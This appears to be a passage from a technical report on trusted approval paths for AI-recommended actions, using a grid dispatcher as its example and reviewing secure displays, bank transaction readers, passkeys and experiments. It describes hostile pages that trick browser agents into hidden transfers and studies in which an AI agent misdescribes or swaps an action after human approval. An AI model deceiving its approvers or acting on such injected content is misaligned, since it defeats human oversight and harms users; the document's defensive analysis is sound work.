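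A wallet needs a way to verify who has reviewed a descriptor. *ERC-8176*, a draft extension, proposes an optional field for signatures from wallet makers, auditors and registry operators. The scheme resembles the signed stylesheets in the XML literature, except that the signatures can come from several parties that don't have to trust one another.

Some critics think the scheme still concentrates too much trust. A contributor to the discussion page *EIP-7730* called centralised registries and signed data "honeypots", because an attacker who compromises one can deceive users on a massive scale. The scheme lets wallets choose their own reviewers, but the objection still has force if most choose the same few. Castillo and colleagues recognise the risk of a poisoned registry and recommend a public history of every change, evidence that the submitter controls the contract, and approval by several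 parties. However, the standard does not cover how registries are run, so none of this is compulsory.

An honest descriptor can also produce a false card, because some of the card's words come from outside the descriptor. Anyone can create a worthless token with the same symbol as a well-known one, such as "USDT". Castillo and colleagues also describe a token with "to vitalik.eth" in its name. When the wallet inserts that name into the sentence, the user appears to be sending money to vitalik.eth, but the real recipient comes later in the line. Castillo and colleagues advise wallets to show the full address next to any name, and they require a clear warning if a wallet cannot verify outside information.

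Descriptors can also control which fields are visible. This keeps cards short, but the descriptor's author then decides what matters to the signer. A reviewer therefore has to examine what the descriptor omits as carefully as what it contains. The reviewer also has to check for omissions when a transaction contains a nested instruction, because the standard permits a wallet with no descriptor for that instruction to show only a digest.

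Adoption was still modest when the scheme launched. Bankless counted more than 40 protocols with descriptors, including large ones like Aave, Lido and Uniswap, and reported that Ledger's wallets already supported them. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* says the scheme will eventually need to cover millions of contracts and dozens of wallets. A few popular contracts probably account for much of the traffic, so the share of transactions covered may grow faster than the share of contracts covered.

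Ledger has some power to make developers provide readable descriptions. According to Ledger's *Clear sign your Earn smart contracts*, it rejects any application in its "Earn" category, which covers services such as staking, if even one transaction lacks such a description. The ERC-7730 standard is still a draft and is changing quickly. Ledger's *ERC-7730 quick reference* describes tools for version 1, which the standard now lists as deprecated in favour of version 2. A wallet must reject a descriptor whose major version it does not support, so the user can be shown unreadable data even when someone has written a good description.

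Coverage matters for security as well as convenience. In an attack like the one on Bybit, the attackers' program would probably have no descriptor that the wallet trusts, so the signer would see a warning or a digest. That would stand out if the signer's other transactions were always readable, but it would mean little if they saw unreadable ones every day. The label "uninspectable" is similarly uninformative when it appears on 87% of ordinary commands.

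A readable instruction can still have an unexpected result. The Ethereum Foundation noted in October 2026 that a valid signature does not always produce the outcome the user wanted, and it is exploring a way to make the network enforce a stated outcome. The dispatcher's card has a similar weakness. Opening N-14 is a command, but the 12 megawatts is partly a forecast, because the load that moves depends on how much electricity customers are using at that moment. The card should label the figure as expected unless the control software enforces it as a limit.

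The electricity company also has to decide who writes its descriptions. The supplier of the AI system is a poor choice, for the same reason that a developer's own descriptor needs outside review. The company's switching engineers could write one template for each permitted action and have a colleague check and sign it, and the trusted renderer would accept only signed templates. If the log also records the template and renderer versions used to draw each card, an investigator can later redraw exactly what the dispatcher should have seen. This comes close to signing the viewing program together with the document. Kain and colleagues doubted that this was feasible for office files, but it is manageable for 15 templates and one small program.

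## A protected display on the operator's own machine

The dispatcher can see the wrong words on the approval card even when a trusted renderer has computed the right ones. The workstation probably also runs email, a web browser and the AI system's own client, which share the screen with the card. The workstation therefore has to keep these programs from covering, altering or imitating the card.

### From the program to the panel

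The renderer draws the card as a bitmap, a grid of coloured dots in memory. The window system, which lets programs share a screen, combines this bitmap with those of other programs. It writes the result to the frame buffer, the memory that holds the picture for the whole screen. The display hardware reads the frame buffer many times a second and sends it to the monitor. Every component on this route can change the card:

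| Component | Its job | How it could change the card |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer | Lays out and draws the card | Draws the wrong text |
| Font | Supplies the shape of each character | Shows "N-41" as "N-14" |
| Window system | Combines the windows of all programs | Covers the card or cuts off part of it |
| Graphics driver and processor | Copy and scale the picture | Alter the picture on its way to the frame buffer |
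| Display controller | Sends the frame buffer to the monitor | Sends a different part of memory |
| Monitor electronics | Turn the signal into light | Change or add dots |

The font is easy to overlook. Modern font files can contain rules that replace one sequence of characters with another, so a malicious font could misrepresent one breaker while displaying every other number on the screen correctly.

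The table omits the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and devices and can therefore interfere at almost any of these points. The kernel also handles the dispatcher's keystrokes and clicks. The techniques below differ mainly in how much of this software the dispatcher has to trust.

### Secure attention keys and separate desktops

A secure attention key is a key combination, such as Control-Alt-Delete in Windows, that the operating system handles itself and never passes to other programs. If a program has drawn a fake login screen, pressing the keys replaces it with the real one. Filyanov, Nas and colleagues point out in *On the Usability of Secure GUIs* (2013) that this works only if the kernel is intact and receives every keystroke first. Users also have to learn to press the keys every time, and the technique covers only operating system functions.

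Windows protects some permission requests in a similar way. When a program requests administrator rights, Windows normally dims the screen and shows the prompt on a separate "secure desktop", where ordinary programs can neither draw nor click. Malware can still draw a convincing copy of the dimmed screen. A fake yes-or-no prompt gains the malware nothing, because Windows never receives the answer, but a fake password prompt captures any password the user types.

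Likewise, a fake approval card cannot open a breaker, because clicking it produces no valid signature. But it can collect the dispatcher's PIN, or leave the dispatcher believing they have rejected a transfer that is still pending. A secure attention key would help with both problems. The recommendation would first appear as an ordinary notification, and the dispatcher would press the key to open the real card. This also works for recommendations that arrive unannounced, since the dispatcher still opens the trusted path.

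The disadvantage is that the operator has to trust the kernel and drivers of a general-purpose operating system, which run to millions of lines of code. An attacker who exploits an error in any of that code may be able to intercept the keys and repaint the secure desktop.

### Window systems that isolate programs

The common window systems of the early 2000s were an even weaker basis for approvals. *Design of the EROS Trusted Window System* (Shapiro, Vanderburgh and colleagues, 2004) traces Microsoft Windows and X11, then the usual window system on Unix, to a Xerox design that assumed all programs were friendly. On X11, for example, a program can request the clipboard's contents, and the window system cannot tell whether the user wanted to paste anything.

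Shapiro and colleagues wrote a trusted window system for EROS, a research operating system, in fewer than 4,500 lines of code. They say it is a tenth the size of earlier trusted window systems. It is smaller mostly because each program draws its own bitmap and gives the display server, the trusted part of the window system, read-only access to it. The server only has to copy rectangles to the screen and fill areas with colour.

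The server also prevents programs from observing one another's windows, normally sends each click or keystroke to only one program, and allows pasting only after it has itself detected a user action. It draws all title bars in a single built-in font, because a program that could choose the font could make a title appear to say something else. Programs still use ordinary fonts inside their own windows, and the designers knew of no way to stop a font's distributor from forging characters. A trusted renderer would therefore need a built-in font as well.

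Earlier systems marked each window with a coloured border to show its security level. Shapiro and colleagues argue that a program can forge any such border by drawing a complete fake window inside its own. EROS therefore adds two signs that ordinary programs cannot produce. When a trusted program's window is active, the server marks a band at the bottom of the screen, which it reserves for its own labels, and tints every other window red. Only a few trusted programs may open such a window. In *setuid vs. EROS constructor*, Shapiro (2005) insisted that ordinary users must never hold this authority, because the damage would extend beyond their own accounts.

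In the prototype, a hostile program could open so many windows that the server ran out of memory. In a control room, this could keep the dispatcher from seeing any card. Common applications were hard to get running on EROS, and the only usability test was an informal one in which a four-year-old drew a picture.

Nitpicker, another research system, also combines coloured borders with a reserved area. Qubes OS, a desktop system available today, runs programs in separate virtual machines (simulated computers), and a privileged part of the system draws a coloured frame around every window. A program in a red-framed window can draw a green-framed window only inside the red frame. A full-screen program would have no visible frame, so Qubes restricts full-screen use by default. The control room could run the AI system's client in one virtual machine and the trusted renderer in another. The dispatcher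 would still have to trust the graphics driver, the monitor and the software that separates the virtual machines.

### A hypervisor beneath the operating system

A hypervisor runs beneath the operating system and controls which memory and devices it can use, so it can protect an approval card even from a compromised kernel. In 2012 Zhou and colleagues used a hypervisor to build a trusted path for ordinary PCs. When the user needs the trusted path, the hypervisor takes the screen and keyboard from the operating system, gives them to a small trusted program, and returns them afterwards.

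The handover is difficult because the operating system normally configures all the devices in a PC. If compromised, it could set up another device to read the frame buffer or intercept data meant for the GPU. The hypervisor has to prevent this before the card appears. The trusted program also needs its own screen and keyboard drivers, which is a good reason to limit the card to plain text.

A simpler approach is to divide the whole computer in two. *Lockdown*, by Vasudevan, Parno and colleagues, describes a heavily protected but restricted "green" environment for sensitive transactions and a "red" one for everything else. Filyanov and colleagues built a similar system for students, with several virtual machines displayed one at a time, full screen. A small trusted kernel drew a bar at the edge of the screen with the name and colour of the current machine.

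These designs would be awkward in a control room because a card that takes over the whole screen hides the network diagram and the alarms, which the dispatcher needs to judge whether S-3 can take another 12 megawatts. Putting trusted copies of both on the card would solve this but would add to the trusted code.

The dispatcher also needs a way to tell that the right hypervisor is running. Attestation can provide the evidence, but a compromised computer could display "hypervisor verified" on its own screen. Zhou and colleagues therefore let the user check the trusted path with a small handheld device.

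### Confirmation screens inside a phone's processor

Many phones have a trusted execution environment that could run an approval screen outside the main operating system. Google introduced such a feature, Android Protected Confirmation, with Android 9 in 2018. *Android Protected Confirmation* (Danisevskis, 2018) describes it as the first in a major mobile operating system. Google's partners planned to use it for bank transfers and medical devices. One of them, Insulet, showed in a test setting how a patient could use it to confirm an insulin dose before a pump delivers it. This is close to the dispatcher's case because the approved command operates physical equipment.

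A payment works roughly as follows, according to Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation*:

1. The bank's app creates a signing key in the phone that can sign only messages the user has confirmed. It registers the public key with the bank, together with an attestation.
2. For each payment, the bank sends a nonce.
3. The app passes the nonce and a sentence, such as "Ashlyn, send $500 to Jordan?", to the trusted screen.
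4. If the user approves, the app uses the key to sign the sentence and the nonce together.
5. The bank checks the signature, the attestation, the nonce and the sentence, and then makes the payment.

The app, which may be malicious, supplies the sentence in step 3. The trusted screen will display that sentence unaltered even if it is misleading, so the protection depends on the bank's check in step 5. Google recommends that the bank generate the sentence from its own data and compare the two texts.

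The guide also warns that the user confirms only the sentence, and that the bank must never assume that the additional data signed with the sentence match it. If the control room put the whole decision packet into those additional data and checked only the signature, a malicious app could show a sentence about N-14 and attach a packet for N-41.

Android Open Source Project's *Protected confirmation implementation* sets strict conditions for phone makers, since the screen has to stay reliable even if an attacker controls the kernel:

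- The software that drives the display panel must be trustworthy.
- No notification may cover the message.
- The screen ignores all input for at least the first second, so a tap meant for another app cannot approve anything.
- If the message does not fit, the phone must cancel the request instead of cutting off the end.
- The screen does not rotate, because a compromised system could exploit rotation to misplace the buttons or distort the text.
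- Other connected displays must usually be blank.

The control room could adopt most of these rules for its own card, but the feature might not work for a dispatcher who uses a screen reader. According to Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt*, it may be unavailable while accessibility services are running.

Few phones ever supported the feature. Ciudad's *Google baraja retirar una proteccion de Android para las transacciones* (2024) reported that it had hardly spread beyond Google's own Pixel phones and that Google was considering withdrawing it. Google's programmers then marked it as deprecated, a signal that developers should stop relying on it. In a note preserved in OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, they explained that few app developers used the feature and that it was expensive for phone makers, each of which had to write and maintain its own screen code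 for the trusted execution environment.

They later reversed the change. The only reason given in OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* is to "fix inadvertent partial deprecation", which leaves open whether Google had changed its plans or intended to deprecate the feature fully later. Google's reference page had no deprecation notice when it was last updated, in February 2026. The feature still officially exists, but nothing suggests that the cost to phone makers has fallen. Google's public sample code is also of little help because, according to notes in a copy kept by Unplugged, it secures neither the input nor the display. An electricity company would have to choose particular phone models and test them.

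The deprecation note recommends keys that work only after the user has authenticated, for example with a fingerprint, though it describes them as less secure than the trusted screen. Even with such a key, a compromised phone could display N-14 and use the user's fingerprint to sign an approval for N-41.

### How the operator recognises the real screen

Any program that can draw on the screen can imitate an approval card. The dispatcher needs a sign that untrusted software cannot produce, and must notice when that sign is missing.

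The usual sign is a reserved screen area like the EROS band. It works only if no other program can draw there, which rules out true full-screen programs. A stricter version gives each security level its own fixed part of the screen, but this leaves less room for everything else.

Filyanov and colleagues tested a reserved bar with 26 students on a laptop with two virtual machines. In the university's virtual machine, the bar was green and showed "PIN Entry secured!". In the other, which ran Windows, it was red and showed "No PIN Entry!". All the students had attended an introduction to the system, and they used their own student cards and PINs.

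The bar seemed to work well at first. When the students had to download a transcript, which required their PIN, 20 of the 22 who were in Windows switched to the university's virtual machine. Later, while the students were answering questions on another laptop, the researchers started a fake copy of the university's program in Windows. For the next download, 11 of the 22 students who were in Windows at that point typed their PIN into the fake, even though the red bar was visible the whole time.

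Part of the explanation may be habit. Of the 20 students who had switched correctly the first time, eight said they always did university tasks there. The fake program removed the need to switch. It deceived seven of the 12 students who had the bar at the top and four of the ten who had it at the bottom, but that difference could easily be chance. The study had no group without a bar, so it cannot show how many students the bar protected. A dispatcher would get more training than these students, but would also see the bar far more often and might stop looking at it.

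An indicator light next to the screen is harder to forge, provided that only trusted software can switch it. It could be a simple two-colour lamp, and programs can still use the whole screen. Filyanov and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people behaved more securely when the keyboard's background lighting showed the level of risk. But a lamp can show only that trusted software controls the screen. If several trusted programs share it, the lamp does not identify which one issued the request. The lamp is also outside the area the dispatcher is reading, so it may be even easier to ignore than a bar.

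The dispatcher can choose a personal image in advance, which the trusted software then shows on every genuine card. Sinclair and Smith (2005), in *The TIPPI Point*, noted that pictures were a popular idea for proving that a website was genuine. An attacker who has never seen the image cannot copy it, but it appears on the screen every day, so a screenshot, a shared screen or a visitor's camera could reveal it. An attacker without the image could show a message such as "image temporarily unavailable" instead. This may well work, since people in a browser study reviewed by Filyanov and colleagues entered their passwords even when the sign of a secure connection was missing.

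The control room can also make fake cards less useful to an attacker by having the dispatcher approve with a button wired directly to the trusted hardware. A fake card then cannot collect a PIN or produce an approval. It could still mislead the dispatcher about what is pending, so the dispatcher should have to open every card with the secure attention key.

### The Verifiable Action Card

Many approvals happen in a web browser, where the hostile content is often the page itself. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a protected approval card for browsers that an AI agent operates. Weng assumed a trusted path without building one, whereas Irshad and colleagues use the browser's own interface, the area around the page that includes the address bar, because a web page cannot draw there.

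In one of their examples, the user asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page has a button labelled "Save draft", but hidden fields in the form behind it order a transfer of 5,000 to an attacker. An ordinary approval prompt takes its wording from the button and asks whether the agent may save a draft. The card works differently:

1. Before the agent submits anything, trusted code reads the form's destination, recipient and amount from the page's underlying structure, and ignores the button's label.
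2. It compares the recipient and amount with the user's original instruction. If either is missing from the instruction, or if the user asked only for information, it marks the action as elevated risk.
3. The browser shows the real details outside the page, with "Deny" as the default answer.
4. If the user approves, the browser checks the recipient and amount again as the data leave.

The researchers tested this on 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks, in 293 trials with five AI models. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, accounted for 248 of the trials.

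| Approval step | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Ordinary prompt | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

The approver was a program, and no person took part. The program refused every action the card marked as elevated risk, which largely explains why no attack succeeded. The check in step 4 stops the attack that changes the recipient after approval. Any other attack could succeed only if the software failed to mark it. The browser could have achieved the same result without an approver by refusing the marked actions itself.

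The trials are therefore better evidence about the marking than about human approval. In these scenarios, the software marked the attacks it needed to, and the approver wrongly blocked no legitimate tasks. This is useful, but the same team wrote both the scenarios and the rules.

The comparison with the ordinary prompt is also confounded, because the simulated human followed different rules in the two conditions, although Irshad and colleagues describe it as identical in both. With the ordinary prompt, it refused only if the text contained an alarming verb, such as "delete", that was absent from the task. Some of the gap between 72% and 0% therefore comes from the simulated human's instructions rather than the card.

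Real approvers would probably let some attacks through. With the card in place, the agent reached the harmful submission in 76% of the attack trials. If a person approved one in five of those despite the warning, about 15% of attacks would succeed (0.76 × 0.2 ≈ 0.15), or slightly fewer because of the check in step 4. The researchers acknowledge that only a study with people can measure this.

The published rules also seem to leave gaps that the scenarios did not test. The code identifies a recipient by the name of the form field, such as "to" or "iban", or by a value that looks like an email address, so a malicious page could evade it by putting an account number in a field called "ref". The code also stores only one recipient, so a second could overwrite the first and the card would show only the second. It detects form submissions and certain keystrokes, so it may miss data sent by a script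 when the user clicks an ordinary part of the page, as happens on many modern pages. The control room would avoid most of this guesswork because the fields of its decision packet have fixed names and meanings.

A page could still draw a fake card inside its own area, although clicking it would not approve anything. More seriously, Irshad and colleagues trust the browser and the operating system completely, so on the dispatcher's workstation their card would protect against a malicious page but not against malware that controls the kernel.

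## Approving on a separate device

Malware that controls the dispatcher's workstation can repaint that screen, but not the screen of a phone lying next to the keyboard. To pass off N-41 as N-14, an attacker then has to compromise the phone as well. The phone gives this protection only if it does the whole job of approval:

1. It receives the decision packet itself and checks the producer's signature.
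2. It draws the approval card on its own screen.
3. It takes the answer from its own buttons or touchscreen.
4. It signs the digest of the packet it has just shown.

The packet and the answer may still travel through the workstation. Malware there can block them, but any change would make a signature invalid.

Many devices sold as a "second factor" do not tie the approval to a particular breaker operation. A typical code generator computes a new six-digit code every 30 seconds from a stored secret and the time. The dispatcher types the code into the workstation, where malware can use it to approve N-41. Kodathala and colleagues tested such codes with simulated approvers. When the AI agent swapped the action after approval, the attack succeeded every time. When the agent gave a false description of the action before approval, 54% of attacks succeeded, the same share as with a narrated prompt.

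This weakness has been publicly known since at least 2008. Koontz (2008) copied an IBM web page to a cryptography mailing list, and the page cites a warning from MELANI, a Swiss government security centre, that two-factor systems offer no protection against such attacks once malware has infected the customer's computer.

### Bank transaction readers

Baentsch, Buhler and colleagues at IBM wrote about online banking, where malware was already altering transfers. They describe how it can change messages in both directions, so the customer sees the intended transfer in the browser while the bank receives a different one. In a Cambridge thesis, Johnson found shortcomings in every existing defence and proposed a small security device that would create a trusted path to the customer.

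The German chipTAN system uses a device of this kind. *Bankgeschaefte per Klick erledigen* (2023), an overview of online banking security, compares it to a pocket calculator with a small display, a slot for the bank card and an optical sensor. A transfer works roughly like this:

1. The customer enters the transfer on the bank's website.
2. The website shows a flickering black-and-white pattern that contains the payment details, and the customer holds the reader against it.
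3. The reader shows the details on its own display, and the customer compares them with the invoice.
4. The reader and the card compute a short code from those details.
5. The customer types the code into the website, and the bank checks that it fits the transfer.

If malware puts another account number into the pattern, that number appears on the reader. If it changes the transfer later, the code no longer matches the transfer. The customer should check the number on the reader against the invoice, not the browser, because malware can make the browser show the same number as the reader. The dispatcher has no equivalent of the invoice because the AI system proposed the switching, so the device has to show enough for the dispatcher to judge the action from the device alone.

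In the photoTAN system, customers use a dedicated reader or a phone app to scan a coloured image instead of a flickering pattern. *On App-based Matrix Code Authentication in Online Banking*, a paper by security researchers at the German university FAU, rates the dedicated reader about as highly as chipTAN, provided the customer checks the display carefully. The researchers consider the app weaker because malware on the phone can manipulate or copy it.

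The protection mostly disappears if the customer starts and confirms a transfer on the same phone. FAU's *AppTAN (In)Security* describes an attack on a system where one app prepares the transfer and another on the same phone supplies the code. Both apps depended on one operating system, and the researchers' software captured transfers and changed them before the customer confirmed. The control room would make the same mistake if the dispatcher read and approved the AI system's recommendations on one tablet.

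IBM's ZTIC, a USB device with a display, is itself the endpoint of the secure connection to the bank's server, and the PC only relays the data (Weigold, Baentsch and colleagues, 2008, *The Zurich Trusted Information Channel*). The customer therefore does not have to copy a code by hand. A similar device in the control room could receive the packet through a compromised workstation without letting the malware read or alter it.

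A separate display does not stop every attack. RedTeam Pentesting's *Man-in-the-Middle Attacks against the chipTAN comfort Online Banking System* showed in 2009 that attackers could still compromise transfers with one version of chipTAN. Batches of payments are a weak point for any small reader, because if the display has room only for the total and the number of payments, an attacker can replace the payees without changing anything the customer sees.

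Other attackers lied to the customer. Schneier (2012), in *Man-in-the-Middle Bank Fraud Attack*, quotes a description of malware called Tatanga, which picked the account from which it could steal the most, started a transfer and displayed a false notice that the bank was testing chipTAN. The code the customer generated for the "test" authorised the theft. Malware on the dispatcher's workstation could likewise display a notice about a test of the approval phones, with instructions to quickly press "approve" on the next request. The control room can make this harder by using a separate key for exercises, having the phone label them clearly, and telling dispatchers that nobody will run a test with a live request.

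### The European rule of dynamic linking

European law requires some of what these readers do. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets technical standards for strong customer authentication, which means identifying a customer by at least two independent factors. For remote electronic payments it also requires dynamic linking, which ties the authentication code to the payment. Article 5, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, has three main conditions:

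- the payer knows the amount and the payee;
- the code is specific to that amount and payee;
- the code the bank accepts matches the original amount and the payee's identity.

Any change to the amount or the payee must invalidate the code. The article also gives the bank a legal duty to protect the integrity of the information that the payer sees.

The regulation has applied since September 2019 and was amended in 2022 and 2023. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a new payment services regulation, which should eventually lead to revised technical standards.

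The dynamic linking rule does not require a separate device. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, says the regulation leaves the technical solution open, so the payer's device does not have to compute the code. A bank can compute it on a server and show the payment in an app. This flexibility makes compliance cheaper, but it also allows systems that use dynamic linking to differ widely in how well they protect against malware.

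The law is also hard to apply to batches. The code must be specific to the total amount and the specified payees, but a single file may list thousands of account numbers. *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* is a question to the EBA about whether the payer must be made aware of every payee in such a file. A digest can cover thousands of payees, but a person cannot read them all on a small screen. If the dispatcher's AI system recommends a sequence of 40 switching steps, one signature can bind them all, but the control room still has to decide how the dispatcher should review them.

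### Hardware wallets and the limits of a small screen

A hardware wallet comes close to matching the list at the start of this section. The private key stays in a secure chip that resists extraction, even by someone who holds the device. The computer sends an unsigned transaction, the wallet shows it, and the chip signs only after the owner confirms on the device.

The connection between a wallet's secure chip and its screen matters as much as the chip. In some wallets, the secure chip drives the screen directly. In others, an ordinary processor sits between them, and malicious software on that processor could show one payment while the chip signs another. The owner could unknowingly sign away money even though the key stayed secure. A buyer therefore needs to know which component controls the screen and buttons, as well as where the wallet stores the key.

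A small screen limits what the owner can check. The two-line title of the dispatcher's approval card has 80 characters, so a display with two lines of 16 characters needs three screens to show it, before any warning or evidence. People who have to page through a request may stop after the first screen, and a designer who wants to avoid paging has to leave something out.

Kodathala and colleagues estimated the effect of showing the approver less information. One of their designs shows only the payee and the amount, as many bank readers do. When the agent's description was honest, this design let through 20% of attacks, compared with 6% for the full card, because altered email text or an extra recipient never appeared on the screen. The approver was a program with assumed error rates, so the exact figures mean little, but people would also miss changes that the screen doesn't show.

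Long identifiers cause a different problem because many people compare only the beginning and the end. An Ethereum address, for example, has 40 characters after its prefix, each with 16 possible values. An attacker needs about 16^8, or 4.3 billion, attempts to match the first four and last four characters of a given address, and a good graphics card can make that many in minutes. Matching all 40 would take about 10^48 attempts. Short names from a fixed equipment list, such as N-14, avoid this problem because the dispatcher can read the whole name.

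At Bybit, separate devices with their own screens did not protect the signers, apparently because the devices did not describe the transaction in a way that was easy to understand.

### Passkeys and Secure Payment Confirmation

Most people already own a device that can sign approvals. A passkey is a pair of keys for one website, and an authenticator keeps the private one. To log in, the user unlocks the authenticator, often with a fingerprint, and it signs a challenge from the website. The standard for this is WebAuthn, and the World Wide Web Consortium published its third version in August 2026. That version, *Web Authentication* (2026), distinguishes platform authenticators, which are part of the user's computer or phone, from roaming ones, such as a USB security key or a phone that approves a login on a laptop.

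An approval system can put a digest of the packet into the challenge so that a passkey signature covers the action, but the authenticator does not show the challenge. Many security keys have no screen, and a phone typically shows the requesting website and the account to be used. The dispatcher therefore has to trust the web page that displays "N-41".

Kodathala and colleagues accept this weakness in their own design. A malicious page from the approval server could show one card and have the phone sign the challenge for another. The AI agent cannot serve such a page because it has no access to the server, but whoever controls the server can obtain a valid signature for an action the dispatcher never saw.

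The first version of WebAuthn had an optional extension that let the authenticator display the text of a transaction. Waite (2021) explained that the second version dropped it because such extensions did not work in practice and browser makers had no interest in supporting them. Lindemann (2024) pointed out in *Revised txAuthSimple extension* that it also practically ruled out ordinary security keys, because it always required the authenticator to show the text.

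For payments, W3C has moved the display into the browser. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) describes the process:

1. The merchant obtains a challenge from the customer's bank.
2. The merchant's page gives the browser the challenge, the payee, the amount and a description of the card.
3. The browser shows the payment details in a window that the page cannot alter.
4. If the customer agrees, the authenticator signs the details together with the challenge.
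5. The bank checks the signature and compares the signed details with the payment it expects.

The last step is essential because the merchant supplies the details. A dishonest merchant could request $100 from the bank and have the browser show $1. The customer would approve $1, and the bank would notice the difference only if it compared the two amounts. Today, banks usually have to trust that the merchant's page showed the right amount.

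The browser can add a signature made with a key that never leaves the computer. This is useful because many passkeys synchronise between a person's devices, so a passkey signature alone may not show which one they used. In a February 2026 email quoted by Jacobs (2026), Darwin Yang of Google announced that this feature had fully launched in the regular version of Chrome for macOS and Windows.

Support for Secure Payment Confirmation is still limited. It became a candidate for standardisation in June 2023 (W3C, 2023) and was still one in July 2026. To advance, it needs two independent implementations that work together. Web Platform DX's *Secure payment confirmation* lists support in Chrome and Edge, which share a browser engine, but not in Firefox or Safari.

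The system also does not yet work with a separate authenticator. Stephen McGruer of Google explained why at the July 2026 meeting of W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2026). The browser first checks silently whether a suitable passkey is available, to avoid asking customers to approve a payment they cannot complete. It cannot reliably check for a passkey on a phone or security key that may be in another room. In August, McGruer presented proposals to W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2026) for supporting more authenticators, including security keys that are already plugged in, and said that most current use was in pilots.

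Even with those changes, the customer would read the payment on the computer and use the other device only to sign. Secure Payment Confirmation therefore protects against a malicious web page but not against a compromised operating system. It also covers only payments. Lindemann observed in 2024 that other transactions had no equivalent and proposed one, using the sharing of health data as an example. A switching action would also need such an equivalent. For now, the electricity company would have to write its own approval app or trust a page from its own server.

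### What the phone added in experiments

Kodathala and colleagues expected a good design to include a phone, so they tested what the phone contributed. They compared their full system with a version that drew the same trusted card on the AI agent's own computer, without a phone or a signature. The main test combined 28 attack scenarios with five kinds of simulated approver, giving 140 combinations, or cells.

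The two versions performed equally in 137 of the 140 cells. They also matched in every test based on AgentDojo, a public collection of tasks and attacks for AI agents. The other three cells differed because only the phone version offered an option to "allow similar" actions in future. In those cells, the option reduced one attack's success rate from 20% to 0% for an approver that read the main fields but sometimes missed a change. For a careless approver, it increased the success rate from 30% to 70%, because one tap also approved later actions.

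The researchers report this as a negative result. Their attacker controlled the AI agent but never the display of the computer it ran on, so the card on that computer was always accurate and a phone could not improve on it. The experiment shows that a trusted card on the same machine is enough against a dishonest agent, provided that the machine protects the card. It cannot show what happens when malware repaints the card.

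That omission matters because attackers do compromise computers, as they did at Radiant Capital. A phone would still show the real action in such an attack, unless the attacker had compromised it too. Its signature also lets an outsider verify later which key approved which action, whereas the version without a phone left no such evidence. Kodathala and colleagues conclude that a phone is worth using if the agent's computer may be compromised or if someone may later need proof of the approval. They did not test whether people read more carefully on a phone, which would require a study with real approvers.

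### Choosing a device for the control room

An electricity company that uses a second device for approvals must first link each device to the right person. Otherwise, an attacker could register a device in the name of a dispatcher who does not have one yet and approve requests as that dispatcher. Kodathala and colleagues prevent this by requiring a one-time token for the first registration and delivering it to the person by a route the AI agent cannot access. In a control room, a security officer could check the dispatcher's identity card and hand over the token in person.

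Devices also get lost or run out of battery. PPC Land's *webauthn level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* notes that a single-device passkey is never backed up, and that the standard advises websites to register a second authenticator or keep another way to recover the account. Synchronised passkeys survive the loss of a phone, but someone who takes over the cloud account may be able to obtain them. A spare device, already registered to the dispatcher and kept in a locked cabinet, is probably the better choice here. The recovery procedure needs as much protection as normal approval, because an attacker can claim to have lost a phone.

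The computing time is negligible. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, the server took 3.5 milliseconds to process a request that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to check the signature, excluding network delays. The dispatcher, however, may need half a minute to pick up the phone, unlock it and read the card. That delay is acceptable when a packet is valid for five minutes, but not when a fault needs action within seconds. Automatic protection equipment should handle such faults, and the dispatcher should still be able to open a breaker manually without the AI system or the phone.

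WebAuthn's default time limit for a request is also five minutes, according to PPC Land. If the phone receives the packet two minutes late, the prompt could stay open after the packet has expired. The server should shorten the limit to the time the packet has left, or the dispatcher may approve a request that the controller then rejects.

Some control rooms forbid phones because they contain radios, cameras and many unrelated apps. The dispatcher can still use a separate device:

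| Device | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | Enough room for a full approval card | Banned in some rooms; contains a lot of other software |
| Handheld optical reader | Needs no radio or cable | Small screen; the dispatcher has to type a code |
| USB device with a screen and buttons | Returns a full signature automatically | Small screen; needs a connection to the workstation |
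| Second fixed terminal on its own network | Room for the card, network diagram and alarms | Expensive; several dispatchers share it |

An optical reader like those for chipTAN suits a room with a strict ban on radios, but the code the dispatcher types is weaker evidence than a digital signature. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, or about 155 decimal digits to type, so these readers produce a short code instead, which the bank checks with a secret it holds. Anyone with that secret could have produced the code, so it does not prove to an outsider that the dispatcher approved the action.

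A second terminal avoids this problem if each dispatcher signs with a personal smart card. It also has room to show the load on S-3 next to the request. But it protects the dispatcher only if it is separate in practice. If the same administrator account can install software on both machines, an attacker who steals that account can change both screens.

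## Executing only what was approved

Suppose the dispatcher reads an accurate card for 12 megawatts and presses "approve". Software still has to turn that approval into a command at the substation. It could attach the approval to a different action, carry out the right action twice, or forge an approval the dispatcher never gave.

### Trusted input

Trusted input is the part of a trusted path that runs from the user to the software. It gives the receiving software good evidence that a keystroke or click came from a person and not from another program. Ordinary operating systems provide little of it. Langweg and Kristiansen, in *Extending the Trusted Path in Client-Server Interaction*, studied Windows 2000 and XP, which pass keystrokes and clicks to programs as messages. Any program on the same desktop could send such a message, and the recipient could not tell it from a real one. Windows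 Vista later stopped programs from sending these messages to more privileged ones, which helps only if the approval program has more privileges than the malware.

*OAMAC* (2026), a proposal for stricter access control, describes a similar gap in Linux, where the kernel does not reliably show its security code whether input came from a physical keyboard or a simulated one. This matters more with AI agents because many operate a computer by simulating clicks. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes sessions that separate an agent from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. An agent in its own session should not be able to press the dispatcher's button, as long as Windows itself has not been compromised.

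Hardware can remove that condition. *Fidelius* (2018) places a small adapter between the keyboard and the computer. In trusted mode, the adapter encrypts each keystroke for a protected program, so the operating system cannot read or forge keystrokes. A light shows when this mode is on, although the designers acknowledge people often ignore such lights.

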